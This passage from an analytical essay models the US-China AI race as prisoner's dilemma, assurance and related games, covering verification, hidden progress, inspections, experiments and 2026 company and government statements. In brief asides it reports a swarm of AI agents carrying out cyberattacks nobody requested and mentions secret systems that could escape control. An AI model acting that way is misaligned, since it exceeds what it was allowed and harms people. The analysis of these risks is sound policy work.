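The first change leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma, because the extra danger affects only mutual racing, not the temptation to race alone. The second makes racing alone exactly as good as mutual restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is true of strict dominance, but racing is still as good as restraint if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. By the formula for required confidence, a state would have to be completely certain that its rival would hold back before it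 was even indifferent between racing and restraint.

The case for restraint is stronger if racing alone is also dangerous, as in RAND's model. Subtracting 1 for that danger, as for mutual racing, would reduce the payoff from racing alone to 2. The game would then be an assurance game in which each side needs 50 percent confidence that the other will hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to focus on the order of the payoffs rather than their exact size, and note that extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory. Their doubts about the prize bring the game only to the boundary between a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game, so it becomes an assurance game only if the shared loss also lowers the payoff from racing alone.

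Less powerful AI might also do less harm if it escaped, so evidence against a decisive advantage could lower estimates of both g and c. RAND treats the two as independent and lists this among the model's limitations.

### When rivals see different stakes

Leaders act on their own estimates of the prize and the danger. In RAND's model, both countries have the same information and draw the same conclusions from it. But if they disagree about the danger, they can be in different games even though the technology is the same. Suppose the United States puts the expected shared loss at 25 and China puts it at 10, with everything else the same as in the earlier example.

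| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 60, 60 | 19, 66 |
| **United States races** | 51, 34 | 35, 50 |

China does better by racing, whatever the United States does. American leaders would hold back if China did, but they will race too if they understand how China sees the race. Both countries then do worse, by their own estimates, than if both had held back. Convincing only one government of the danger does not change the outcome, and the same would be true with the roles swapped if China were the more worried of the two.

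Even if both governments put the loss at 25, each also has to believe that the other does. Suppose American leaders think there is a 70 percent chance that China shares their estimate, and an 80 percent chance that it would hold back if it did. If they expect China to race otherwise, they see a 56 percent chance that it holds back, which is below the required 64, so they race. Uncertainty about the size of a loss did little harm to cooperation in Barrett and Dannenberg's climate experiments, but those players all knew that the others faced the same uncertainty.

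There is little direct evidence of what either government believes. Roussel and colleagues think that leaders increasingly see a loss of control as damaging. They point to the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks from frontier AI, and to the safety institutes that several governments then founded. These are signs of official concern, but founding an institute is a far smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead. The 2023 American order on sharing safety information, which Roussel and colleagues also cite, is no longer in force.

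Opinions within a country can also diverge. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 percent of American liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI could end humanity. By September 2026, the figure had risen to 61 percent among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44 percent. If officials come to differ in the same way, an election could move the United States from one game to the other, and a rival considering an agreement would have to estimate the next president's beliefs as well as the current one's.

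## Whether each side can see the other's moves in time

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause in AI development if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* to introduce the problem. Both men described the preferences of an assurance game, but they had no way to know that the others had stopped.

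In an assurance game, each country will hold back if it is confident enough that the other will, and observation can provide that confidence. In RAND's example with a shared loss of 25, each country must be more than 64 percent sure of the other's restraint, and inspectors could raise its confidence past that point without changing any payoff. In a prisoner's dilemma, confidence is not enough, so observation helps only by making retaliation possible. Cheating must then be detected early enough for retaliation to hurt the country that cheated.

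RAND's repeated model gives a rough idea of how long a rival might be able to wait before responding to cheating. In the example with a shared loss of 10, cheating is worthwhile only if AGI is more than 62.5 percent likely to arrive before the rival responds. If the chance of arrival is 10 percent a round, the rival can wait at most nine rounds and still deter cheating. If the chance is 40 percent, it can wait only one. These figures again assume that the cheat's head start does not last.

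### Pacing the frontier

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which a head start does last. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any moment. Safety, which stands for alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed v between 0 and 1. A disaster can strike at any time, but only while the more capable firm is above the level safety has reached, and the risk may grow with the gap. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pausing doesn't remove the danger at once, because the systems a firm has already built stay dangerous until safety catches up.

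Before a disaster, a firm's profits grow with its own capability (at rate α) and shrink with its rival's (at the smaller rate β).

Under the "pacing" strategy, tied firms race while safety is ahead of them, then advance together at the same speed as safety. If they are already slightly past safety, both pause until it catches up, but if they are far past it, they keep racing because waiting would not be worthwhile. A firm that is behind races to catch up, which adds no danger because the danger depends only on the leader's capability. The leader slows down or pauses to let it catch up, sometimes after racing a little further, unless the wait would be so long that the leader prefers to race forever.

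Whether firms will follow this strategy depends on how the danger of racing, a constant rate h, compares with two possible gains in profit growth. If tied firms race instead of pacing, each firm's capability grows faster by 1 − v, so its profits grow faster by (1 − v)(α − β). If h is below that figure, both firms are better off racing. If one firm races while its rival's path stays the same, its profits grow faster by (1 − v)α. If h is above this larger figure, the danger outweighs the gain even for a firm whose rival doesn't respond.

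When α is 2, β is 1 and v is 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The table gives each firm's payoff as a multiple of its current profit rate, assuming a discount rate of 3.

| Danger of racing (h) | Both race | Both pace | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Only racing |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.40 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.5 | 0.29 | 0.40 | Only pacing |

The first row is deadlock, and the second is an assurance game. In the third, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm with a lead would do better to slow down for a while even if its rival never did.

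No row is a prisoner's dilemma, because the firms see each other's moves immediately. A firm that speeds up gains no lead before its rival matches it, so both end up racing. Tied firms can therefore keep pacing whenever both prefer mutual pacing to mutual racing.

Pacing is easier to sustain when the danger is greater, firms are more patient or safety progresses faster. Patience matters only if the danger grows as the race goes on, because a patient firm gives more weight to the later, more dangerous stages. Faster safety progress helps because firms that pace themselves give up less growth. If v rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the boundaries fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and firms facing a danger of 0.3 can sustain pacing where before they would only race. But when the danger starts at zero and rises steadily with the distance from safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances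 almost as fast as the firms can.

### When progress is hidden

AI companies usually have internal models more advanced than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh add this to their model by assuming that a new capability becomes visible only when the firm deploys it, after a lag L. A firm that races in secret builds a lead of (1 − v)L before its rival can react. The rival then races too, but it never closes the gap because both are moving at full speed.

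When h is below the lower boundary, pacing fails whatever the lag, and at or above the upper boundary it can survive any lag. Between the two, it survives only if the lag is short enough. If the danger is the same at every distance above safety, their formula gives these limits for the example:

| Danger of racing (h) | Longest lag at which firms can sustain pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
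| 0.9 | 0.61 |

The units of time are arbitrary, but the limit is about seven times as long in the last row as in the first. If the lag exceeds this limit, each firm would gain by secretly breaking an arrangement that both prefer to mutual racing, a temptation that would not exist if the firms could see each other clearly. The game then becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, work inside them and track their internal progress.

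The model describes firms that maximize profits. In a footnote, Fudenberg and Koh say only that the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. One reason for caution is that the model leaves out the decisive breakout that Aschenbrenner fears, because a firm that falls behind keeps earning money and can always respond. Hidden systems are also harmless in the model until a firm deploys them, whereas a secret government system could escape or be used in a cyberattack. However, the firms count only their own lost profits as the cost of a disaster, so governments that also counted the harm to their citizens would find pacing easier to sustain.

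### When faster detection makes each side wait

In *Racing to Ruin*, the same economists study firms that can stop only once, and for good. A rival learns of the stop after a random delay. Until then it keeps advancing, so the firm that stopped falls behind and the danger continues. If the average delay is long enough (more than 15 units of time in one example), neither firm has reason to stop first, and racing until disaster strikes becomes an equilibrium. When detection is very fast, firms go only slightly past the point at which they should have stopped.

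They then suppose that either firm might be an irrational type that never stops, much like the "bad type" in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model of the security dilemma. Faster detection still encourages a firm to stop first, because a rational rival will soon follow. But it now also reduces what a firm loses by racing until it sees its rival stop, and if both firms wait for the other, neither stops.

In another example, each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that the other is rational. Such low trust can be enough because racing is very dangerous. If the average delay is longer than about 2.3 units of time, both firms can stop at an agreed moment. If it is shorter than about 0.56, one can safely stop first. Between those values neither plan works, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore undo an agreement to stop simultaneously, although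 a large enough improvement would make restraint possible again.

### When knowing a rival's strength adds danger

Inspectors who check whether a rival has stopped may also learn how capable it is. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) study the effect of knowing a rival's capability. They add luck to the model by Armstrong and his colleagues, in which each team trades safety for speed. Their "decisiveness" parameter measures how reliably the better-performing state wins.

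As in the original model, states take the fewest risks when they don't even know their own capability. If each state already knows its own capability, learning its rival's too can raise or lower the risk. A state that learns it is far behind may give up the race instead of taking risks to catch up, but two states that learn they are almost level may abandon most of their precautions. The first effect is stronger when luck matters a lot, and the second can be stronger when a small lead decides the race.

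In the extreme case where luck plays no part, the leader's safety level equals the gap in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The follower's safety level is the leader's multiplied by one minus enmity. If enmity and the gap are both 0.9, the leader takes every precaution. If the gap shrinks to 0.09, the leader's safety level falls to 0.1 and the follower's to 0.01, so a disaster is at least 90 percent likely whoever wins.

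Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, so accurate information might have calmed the race. Sputnik instead intensified the race, because its launch showed the United States that a close rival had got ahead and led Eisenhower to speed up the American satellite programme. These cases fit the model but are weak evidence for it, because they mostly show states building faster rather than taking fewer precautions.

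The balance between the two effects may shift as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so extra effort brought no clear advantage. By 1942 the American government could forecast how long the work would take. If AI follows the same path, openness about capabilities would be safest early and most dangerous near the end.

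This model suggests that inspections carry a risk if a pause collapses. By then, inspectors might have shown two rivals that they are nearly level, which is when the model predicts the least caution. It doesn't show that inspections would make a pause more dangerous, because the states in it have no agreement to keep.

### What the first defector stands to gain

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a report on hardware for AI agreements, offer a simple way to compare such agreements. The hardware would be a secure processor attached to an AI chip, which could prove what the chip had been used for or block forbidden uses. They give the value 1 to keeping an agreement and 0 to both defeat and catastrophe. U is the value of winning a race, d is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and f is the chance that the first state to defect wins if there is no catastrophe. Neither side gains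 by defecting if

U × (1 − d) × f < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, the agreement is stable as long as f is below 74 percent. A defector that its rival detects at once has little better than an even chance, so fast detection leaves a comfortable margin. The margin depends heavily on U, however. If winning is worth 2, f must stay below 56 percent, and even a small head start makes defection worthwhile. At the other extreme, no head start is large enough to justify defection if d is above 1 − 1/U, which is 33 percent when U is 1.5. (Aarne and Petrie print this limit as 1/U, which does not follow from their inequality.)

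They use the test to compare two kinds of agreement. Under the first, the hardware only reports violations. A defector quickly loses the advantage of surprise, which keeps f near 50 percent, but both sides still have unrestricted chips and could start a very fast race. Under the second, the chips block forbidden work. Cheating is much harder, but a state that found a flaw could gain a larger lead than under the first, because its rival's chips would remain locked.

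The test probably makes agreements look somewhat too stable, because it gives defeat by a rival the same value as a catastrophe. If defeat were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit on f in the first example would fall from 74 to about 68 percent. The test applies only if a state expects its rival to keep the agreement.

### What inspectors could see in 2026

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies urged the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development. The request, which OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed, implies that the tools were not yet ready. Sceptics of a slowdown go further, arguing that governments would accept only verification methods that protect their secrets, and that these cannot yet withstand a state determined to cheat. A government might, for example, extract the secret keys from a chip or use lasers to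 alter its memory. Preventing such attacks could take years of research.

The AI Frontiers opinion article *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that human inspectors could monitor compliance now. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading companies, with access to code, messages and records of computing use. To find hidden projects, they would compare chipmakers' production and sales records with the computing power each country declared, then check satellite images and electricity use. Inspectors would detect violations at known companies sooner, while the chip records would limit how much undeclared computing a country could do elsewhere.

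AI Frontiers cites the American and Russian inspectors who counted each other's warheads, but an inspector who reads an AI company's code might learn how to build better AI, while counting warheads doesn't teach anyone to build better warheads. Coe and Vaynman found this conflict between transparency and security in arms control. The article argues that AI companies' secrets are easy to steal anyway, so inspections would reveal little that a rival couldn't already get. If so, that also helps with the defector's test, because a rival that can steal a new method is less likely to fall far behind. But a government that expects to improve its security would have more to lose from inspections.

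Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more pessimistic in the collection from Perry World House and RAND. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its military and civilian uses look alike and depend on the same systems. Inspecting an AI model closely enough to rule out military use could reveal a great deal about its owner's forces and economy, whereas inspecting a nuclear power station reveals little about a country's conventional forces. They therefore propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to recognize, for example by giving it distinct hardware or watermarks.

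Their objection applies only partly to a slowdown. A limit on large training runs would cover civilian and military projects alike, so inspectors would not need to tell them apart, but inspections could still expose secrets. The cartel would make military systems easier to observe but would not show whether either side was holding back on frontier AI.

How quickly inspectors must detect a violation depends on what a defector could do with its lead. James Fearon's essay in the same collection gives reasons to think that a lead would not be decisive, though it does not discuss inspections. An attack on all of a rival's nuclear weapons would be a single, enormously complicated operation that nobody could test in advance. The weaker state could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or smuggle small nuclear devices into the other country. North Korea already deters invasion by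 much richer and better-armed states. If Fearon is right, a state that discovered a breakout months late could still protect itself from conquest and retaliate in later rounds.

Leaders might not believe this, however, and Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, agrees with Patell and Guest that stability depends on what leaders believe. A government that wrongly believed a lead of a few weeks was decisive would demand almost immediate detection. Mueller also notes that a state may not know who carried out a cyberattack or sabotage. That would weaken any agreement that relied on retaliation, because a state must know whom to punish.

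## Whether the leader and the follower face the same game

Two rivals who can see each other's every move may still want different things if one is ahead. Most of the game models so far give both sides the same chance of winning, but the United States currently leads China. Using benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December 2026 the best Chinese model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap between open-weight and closed models in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Neither figure covers models that companies keep for their own use, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

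### When one side is ahead

In a slightly modified version of RAND's model, the follower has more to gain from racing than the leader. First place is still worth 100 and second place 20, and both countries suffer an expected loss of 15 if either races. Suppose the leader has an 80 percent chance of coming first when both go at the same pace. Racing alone raises the leader's chance only to 90 percent, because it was likely to win anyway, but raises the follower's chance from 20 to 50 percent.

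| | Follower holds back | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader holds back** | 84, 36 | 45, 45 |
| **Leader races** | 77, 13 | 69, 21 |

The leader would rather hold back if the follower does, since 84 beats 77. The follower does better by racing in both cases. A leader who understands this will race too, and both end up 15 worse off than if both had held back. In the earlier example of this kind, the two governments disagreed about the danger. Here they agree about it and differ only in their position. (In the "Subversion" world of Roussel and colleagues, the leader pauses even though the follower races.)

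The leader could change the follower's mind by making second place more attractive, for instance by promising a share of the benefits. If second place were worth 60 instead of 20, the follower would gain only 12 by racing alone, less than the loss of 15. Both countries would then face an assurance game, in which the leader would need to be 52 percent confident that the other would cooperate, and the follower 57 percent.

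A follower that is very far behind also has less reason to race. If racing alone raised its chance of winning from 2 to 6 percent, it would gain 3.2 and lose 15. A three-month gap is probably too small to discourage a follower in this way.

The two sides may also disagree about what a pause should preserve. If both stop where they are, the follower accepts second place for as long as the agreement lasts, as Japan did under the naval agreements of 1922. If the follower is allowed to catch up first, the leader gives up its advantage. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leading company is often willing to wait for its rival, because it keeps earning profits and a tie does not threaten it. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) takes a different view of the contest between states, calling it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of authoritarian governments.

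### What people do when they fall behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and analysed the choices of 338 people in 172 pairs. Each person played a company and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, for an average of nine rounds.

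The company that was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies shared the prize. But a winner, unlike a loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

Each round also gave players a small payoff. A player got 2.4 for choosing Unsafe when the other chose Safe (T), 2 if both chose Unsafe (P), 1 if both chose Safe (R) and 0.6 for choosing Safe when the other chose Unsafe (S). Since T > P > R > S, a single round is a deadlock game.

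The risk of a setback can change this over the whole race. Two players who always choose Safe share the prize and earn 1 a round, for an expected total of 50 + 9, or 59. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect 50 + 18, or 68, multiplied by their chance of avoiding a setback. If p is the maximum risk, that comes to 68 × (1 − p), which is below 59 only when p is above about 13 percent. Using the same method for the other combinations shows which game each group was in, if players had to stick to one choice throughout:

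| Maximum risk | Unsafe alone (T) | Both Safe (R) | Both Unsafe (P) | Safe alone (S) | Game | Unsafe choices after round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock | 64 percent |
| 60 percent | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Assurance game | 56 percent |
| 90 percent | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Assurance game | 56 percent |

By the formula for required confidence, a player facing a maximum risk of 60 percent should choose Safe only if they are at least 68 percent sure that the other player will. If the maximum risk is 90 percent, they need to be only 3 percent sure. Yet the two groups chose Unsafe equally often, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before the experiment that the higher risk would make people more careful. A separate test of each person's willingness to gamble did not predict their choices either.

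One reason may be that players could change their choice from round to round. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, a player who chooses Unsafe once against an opponent who always chooses Safe wins by half a step and runs only a 10 percent risk. That is worth about 99, compared with 59 for staying safe. As in the model by Armstrong and his colleagues, a player who would stay safe if the only choice were between two extremes is still tempted to take a small risk.

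The opponent's last move was the best predictor of what a player did next. For a player who had just chosen Safe, seeing the opponent choose Unsafe raised the odds of switching to Unsafe by about 80 to 90 percent, enough to turn a 50 percent chance into roughly 65 percent.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is much weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for a player one step further behind, which would turn an even chance into 57 percent. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis ignored each player's first move (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction, with those ahead taking more risks. The effect of position is also hard to separate from players' own preferences, because people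 who like to choose Unsafe tend to get ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had found nothing, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect.

Such an experiment cannot show what states will do. Its players were individuals with a few pounds at stake, who could not negotiate or inspect each other and who risked only their own earnings, not a shared loss. But it can test general claims about races. The results count against the idea that people will slow down simply because the danger is greater, and they suggest that people can push each other into taking risks even when they have no special liking for risk.

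### How a third developer changes the game

A deal between two countries may fail because of a developer outside it. In RAND's example with a shared loss of 25, a country should hold back only if it is more than 64 percent sure that nobody else will race. If a third developer could cause the same loss, and racing still brought the same gain, two countries that trusted each other completely would both race once they thought the third was more than 36 percent likely to race. With a fourth developer, the third and fourth would each have to be about 80 percent likely to hold back for the two countries to do so, if they decided independently.

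A third developer that is behind can't cause the same danger immediately. If it needs six months to reach the point where the two leaders stopped, they can pause for about six months before it overtakes them. They could use that time to bring it into the agreement or cut off its supply of chips.

*Humans Are More Diverse* extends the race game to as many as five companies. A fixed benefit of 4 per round is divided among them according to speed, and each company that chooses Safe pays 1. More companies mean a smaller share of the benefit and of the final prize for each, but the cost of safety stays the same. Applying these rules to a race of average length gives the following thresholds:

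| Companies | All Safe beats all Unsafe if the maximum risk is above | No company gains by always choosing Unsafe alone if it is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 percent | 51 percent |
| 3 | 20 percent | 69 percent |
| 4 | 26 percent | 78 percent |
| 5 | 33 percent | 83 percent |

If the maximum risk is 60 percent, two companies could therefore be in an assurance game, but adding a third would turn it into a prisoner's dilemma. When language models played the game in groups of three to five, unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players, and the pattern differed from model to model. This is weak evidence about real companies, since some of the models could recite the rules but not keep track of the race.

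### What each game predicts

Models and experiments cannot reveal which game the real rivals think they are in, but their conduct might. Each game predicts a different pattern:

| Game | Pauses alone | Offers to pause if the rival does | When the rival cannot race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony | Yes | Does not need to | Holds back |
| Assurance game | Briefly at most, to reassure the rival | Yes, and wants verification | Holds back |
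| Prisoner's dilemma | No | Perhaps, to make the rival slow down | Races |
| Deadlock | No | No | Races |

Conditional offers are weaker evidence of an actor's intentions than its actions, because a player that planned to cheat would make the same offers. The more revealing actions are accepting inspection, giving something up before its rival does, and continuing to race after the rival has fallen out of contention.

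### What the companies have offered

In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve AI more slowly. He had thought that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development in the summer of 2026, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He thought an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

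His plan has three steps. AI companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law would otherwise prevent this. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and asked governments to require it of other companies.

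In November, Amodei attached firmer conditions concerning China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he wanted the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. He called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first. In December, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. According to *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (EconoTimes, 2026), he doubted that such a halt would last. He preferred measures such as national regulation, export controls and limits on distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers.

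The demand for a verifiable freeze fits an assurance game. But Amodei also cited the benefits of AI as a reason not to pause, and that reason would still hold if China stopped. He seems to want a slower race that the United States still wins, which is a leader's preference and may be hard for a follower to accept.

The employees' July statement called for tools to slow AI development but did not commit anyone to using them, so OpenAI and Anthropic gave up little by endorsing it.

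Anthropic gave up more in November, when Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continued. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. It therefore did almost nothing to reduce the danger directly, but it could still work as a signal if Anthropic sacrificed something by delaying. Six weeks is half of the three-month gap between the best public American and Chinese models, so the sacrifice may have been real, but it would have been much smaller if Anthropic needed the time to fix its security anyway.

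### What the two governments have agreed

China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September. Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Among the results, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

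When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that use AI. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced this the next day. In the same interview, covered in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the meeting, the US government had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries.

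None of these agreements slows either side down. Even two governments that both preferred racing would want a way to explain an accident before it became a crisis, so the incident channel is compatible with every game in the table, including deadlock. Bessent said the military agreement had nothing to do with the competition.

In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) noted in September that Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. If he believes those fears are unfounded, he has little to gain from mutual restraint, and his conduct fits deadlock better than an assurance game.

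Xi's position is harder to interpret. A country that is behind gains from almost any rule that slows the leader, so it would call for coordination whether or not it meant to comply. China is also still trying to catch up. Bessent said China had ordered few of the American chips it was still allowed to buy, because it was trying to build its own supply. Accepting inspectors, or a freeze that left it three months behind, would be better evidence that China meant to comply than a call for coordination.

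### Sincere offers, commercial interest and cheap talk

Three readings of the companies' statements fit most of the record. The first is that the companies are sincere, and the main evidence for this is that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals. A company that planned to break an agreement in secret would have good reason to keep outsiders away, although it might let them in and hope to control what they saw.

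The statements may also serve the companies' commercial interests. Rules that slow everyone down tend to protect whoever is ahead, and export controls and limits on distillation would hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused the company of exaggerating risks and trying to shape regulation in its own favour. He also says that its safety practices help it recruit, which pushes other companies to copy them. The offers can be both self-interested and sincere, since every player in an assurance game cooperates because it expects to gain. But a company's support for rules that burden its rivals is weak evidence that it is willing to hold back. Support for a rule that burdened Anthropic more than its competitors would be stronger evidence.

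Alternatively, the offers may be cheap talk. A company that promises to stop once China has verifiably stopped gives up nothing if China will never agree, and demanding that China also accept export controls makes agreement less likely. It would be evidence against this reading if the companies helped bring about a verified halt in China, for example by paying for verification research or accepting a deal that let China catch up part of the way.

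American export controls offer a partial test of the US government's preferences, because they are meant to hold China back. Bessent thinks China's chip industry is "probably many years behind". If the government were in an assurance game and felt sure that China could not keep up, it should be willing to slow down. Instead, it has urged its companies to stay ahead, which looks more like a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock. However, China's models are much closer to the frontier than its chips are, so American officials may not believe that the controls have worked.

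## Which kind of agreement each game calls for

American and Chinese leaders have not made clear which game they think they are in, but they still have to decide what to negotiate. An agreement that works in one game can be useless in another, because cooperation fails for different reasons:

| Problem | Why cooperation fails | What an agreement has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Each side gains by racing even if the other holds back | Penalties, rewards or retaliation that remove the gain |
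| Assurance game | Each side fears that the other will race | Verification and reassurance |
| Summation good | Each contributor pays the full cost and gets a small part of the benefit | Shared costs, and a way to exclude or penalize free riders |
| Weakest-link good | One member cannot or will not do its part | Help or pressure for that member |
| Best-shot good | Each possible funder waits for another | One funder, or a few who split the bill |
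| Deadlock | Both sides want the race | Nothing on restraint, unless they change their minds about the danger |

In RAND's prisoner's dilemma, where the shared loss is 10, a country whose rival holds back gets 66 by racing and 60 by holding back. If a rival that has kept the agreement can impose a penalty of 10 on a country that races alone, racing alone is worth only 56. The game becomes an assurance game, in which each country needs to be at least 80 percent confident that the other will hold back. If outside countries impose the same penalty on anyone who races, the required confidence falls to 60 percent, because racing when the rival also races is worth 10 less too. If the outsiders' penalty is above 16, a country does better to hold back whatever its rival does.

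When the shared loss is 25, a country that races alone gets 9 less than it would from mutual restraint, so no penalty is needed. Holding back is its better choice if it is more than 64 percent confident that its rival will do the same. Suppose it starts out 50 percent confident and sends inspectors who never raise a false alarm but miss two violations in five. If they find nothing, its confidence rises to 71 percent, which is above the threshold. RAND adds that both countries need common knowledge of the danger, meaning that each recognizes it, knows that the other does, knows that the other knows this, and so on.

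In the five-country summation example, a contribution cost 4 and returned only 2 to the country that made it. If all five shared the bill for each contribution equally, a country would pay 0.80 towards its own contribution and get 2 back. But a country could still refuse to join, so the others would have to withhold something worth more to it than it saved by staying out. Cooperation is easier in the best-shot task. When the project cost 12 and was worth 10 to each country, no country would pay for it alone, but two could pay 6 each and gain 4 each. Neither would pull out, because the project would then collapse. The other three could free-ride without doing any harm.

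### What a wrong diagnosis costs

A government that believes it is in an assurance game may hold back first. If the shared loss is really 10, its rival will race anyway, and the government will get 34 instead of the 50 it would have got by racing too. A government that wrongly believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma will race. If the shared loss is really 25, a rival that would have held back will race in response, and each will get 35 instead of 60.

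A government therefore loses 16 by mistaken restraint and 25 by mistaken racing. If it could not tell which example it was in, it should hold back if it thought the assurance game more than 39 percent likely, provided that its rival would match its choice in that game. If it thought the rival only 80 percent likely to answer restraint with restraint, the threshold would rise to 49 percent. A larger first-mover prize would increase the loss from mistaken restraint and raise both thresholds.

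A government that holds back by mistake will discover its error if it can see its rival racing. But if it races by mistake, it will see its rival race too and will probably conclude that it was right, as in Plous's perceptual dilemma.

This is a reason to try restraint briefly, if a failed trial would do little harm. Suppose two countries are racing, the shared loss is 25, and AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round. One country holds back for a round to see whether its rival will follow. If the rival doesn't, the country ends up 1.6 worse off, and if it does, about 21 better off. The trial is worthwhile if it has more than a 7 percent chance of success. But this assumes that the rival's head start disappears after the round. If the rival permanently kept its 70 percent chance of winning, a failed trial would lose 16 and a successful one would gain only 6.5, so the trial would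 need more than a 71 percent chance of success.

### Threatening to throttle China's progress

A state that wants to penalize racing needs something to threaten its rival with. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a deal that binds both countries. The obvious tool would be American control over advanced chips and rented computing power.

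In the earlier example of a leader and a follower, the follower got 36 if both held back and 45 if it raced alone, because racing alone gave it a 50 percent chance of coming first. If throttling by the leader cut that chance to 30 percent, racing alone would be worth only 29, and the follower would do better to hold back if the leader did. The leader would want to carry out the threat, because throttling a follower that raced would raise the leader's payoff from 45 to 61.

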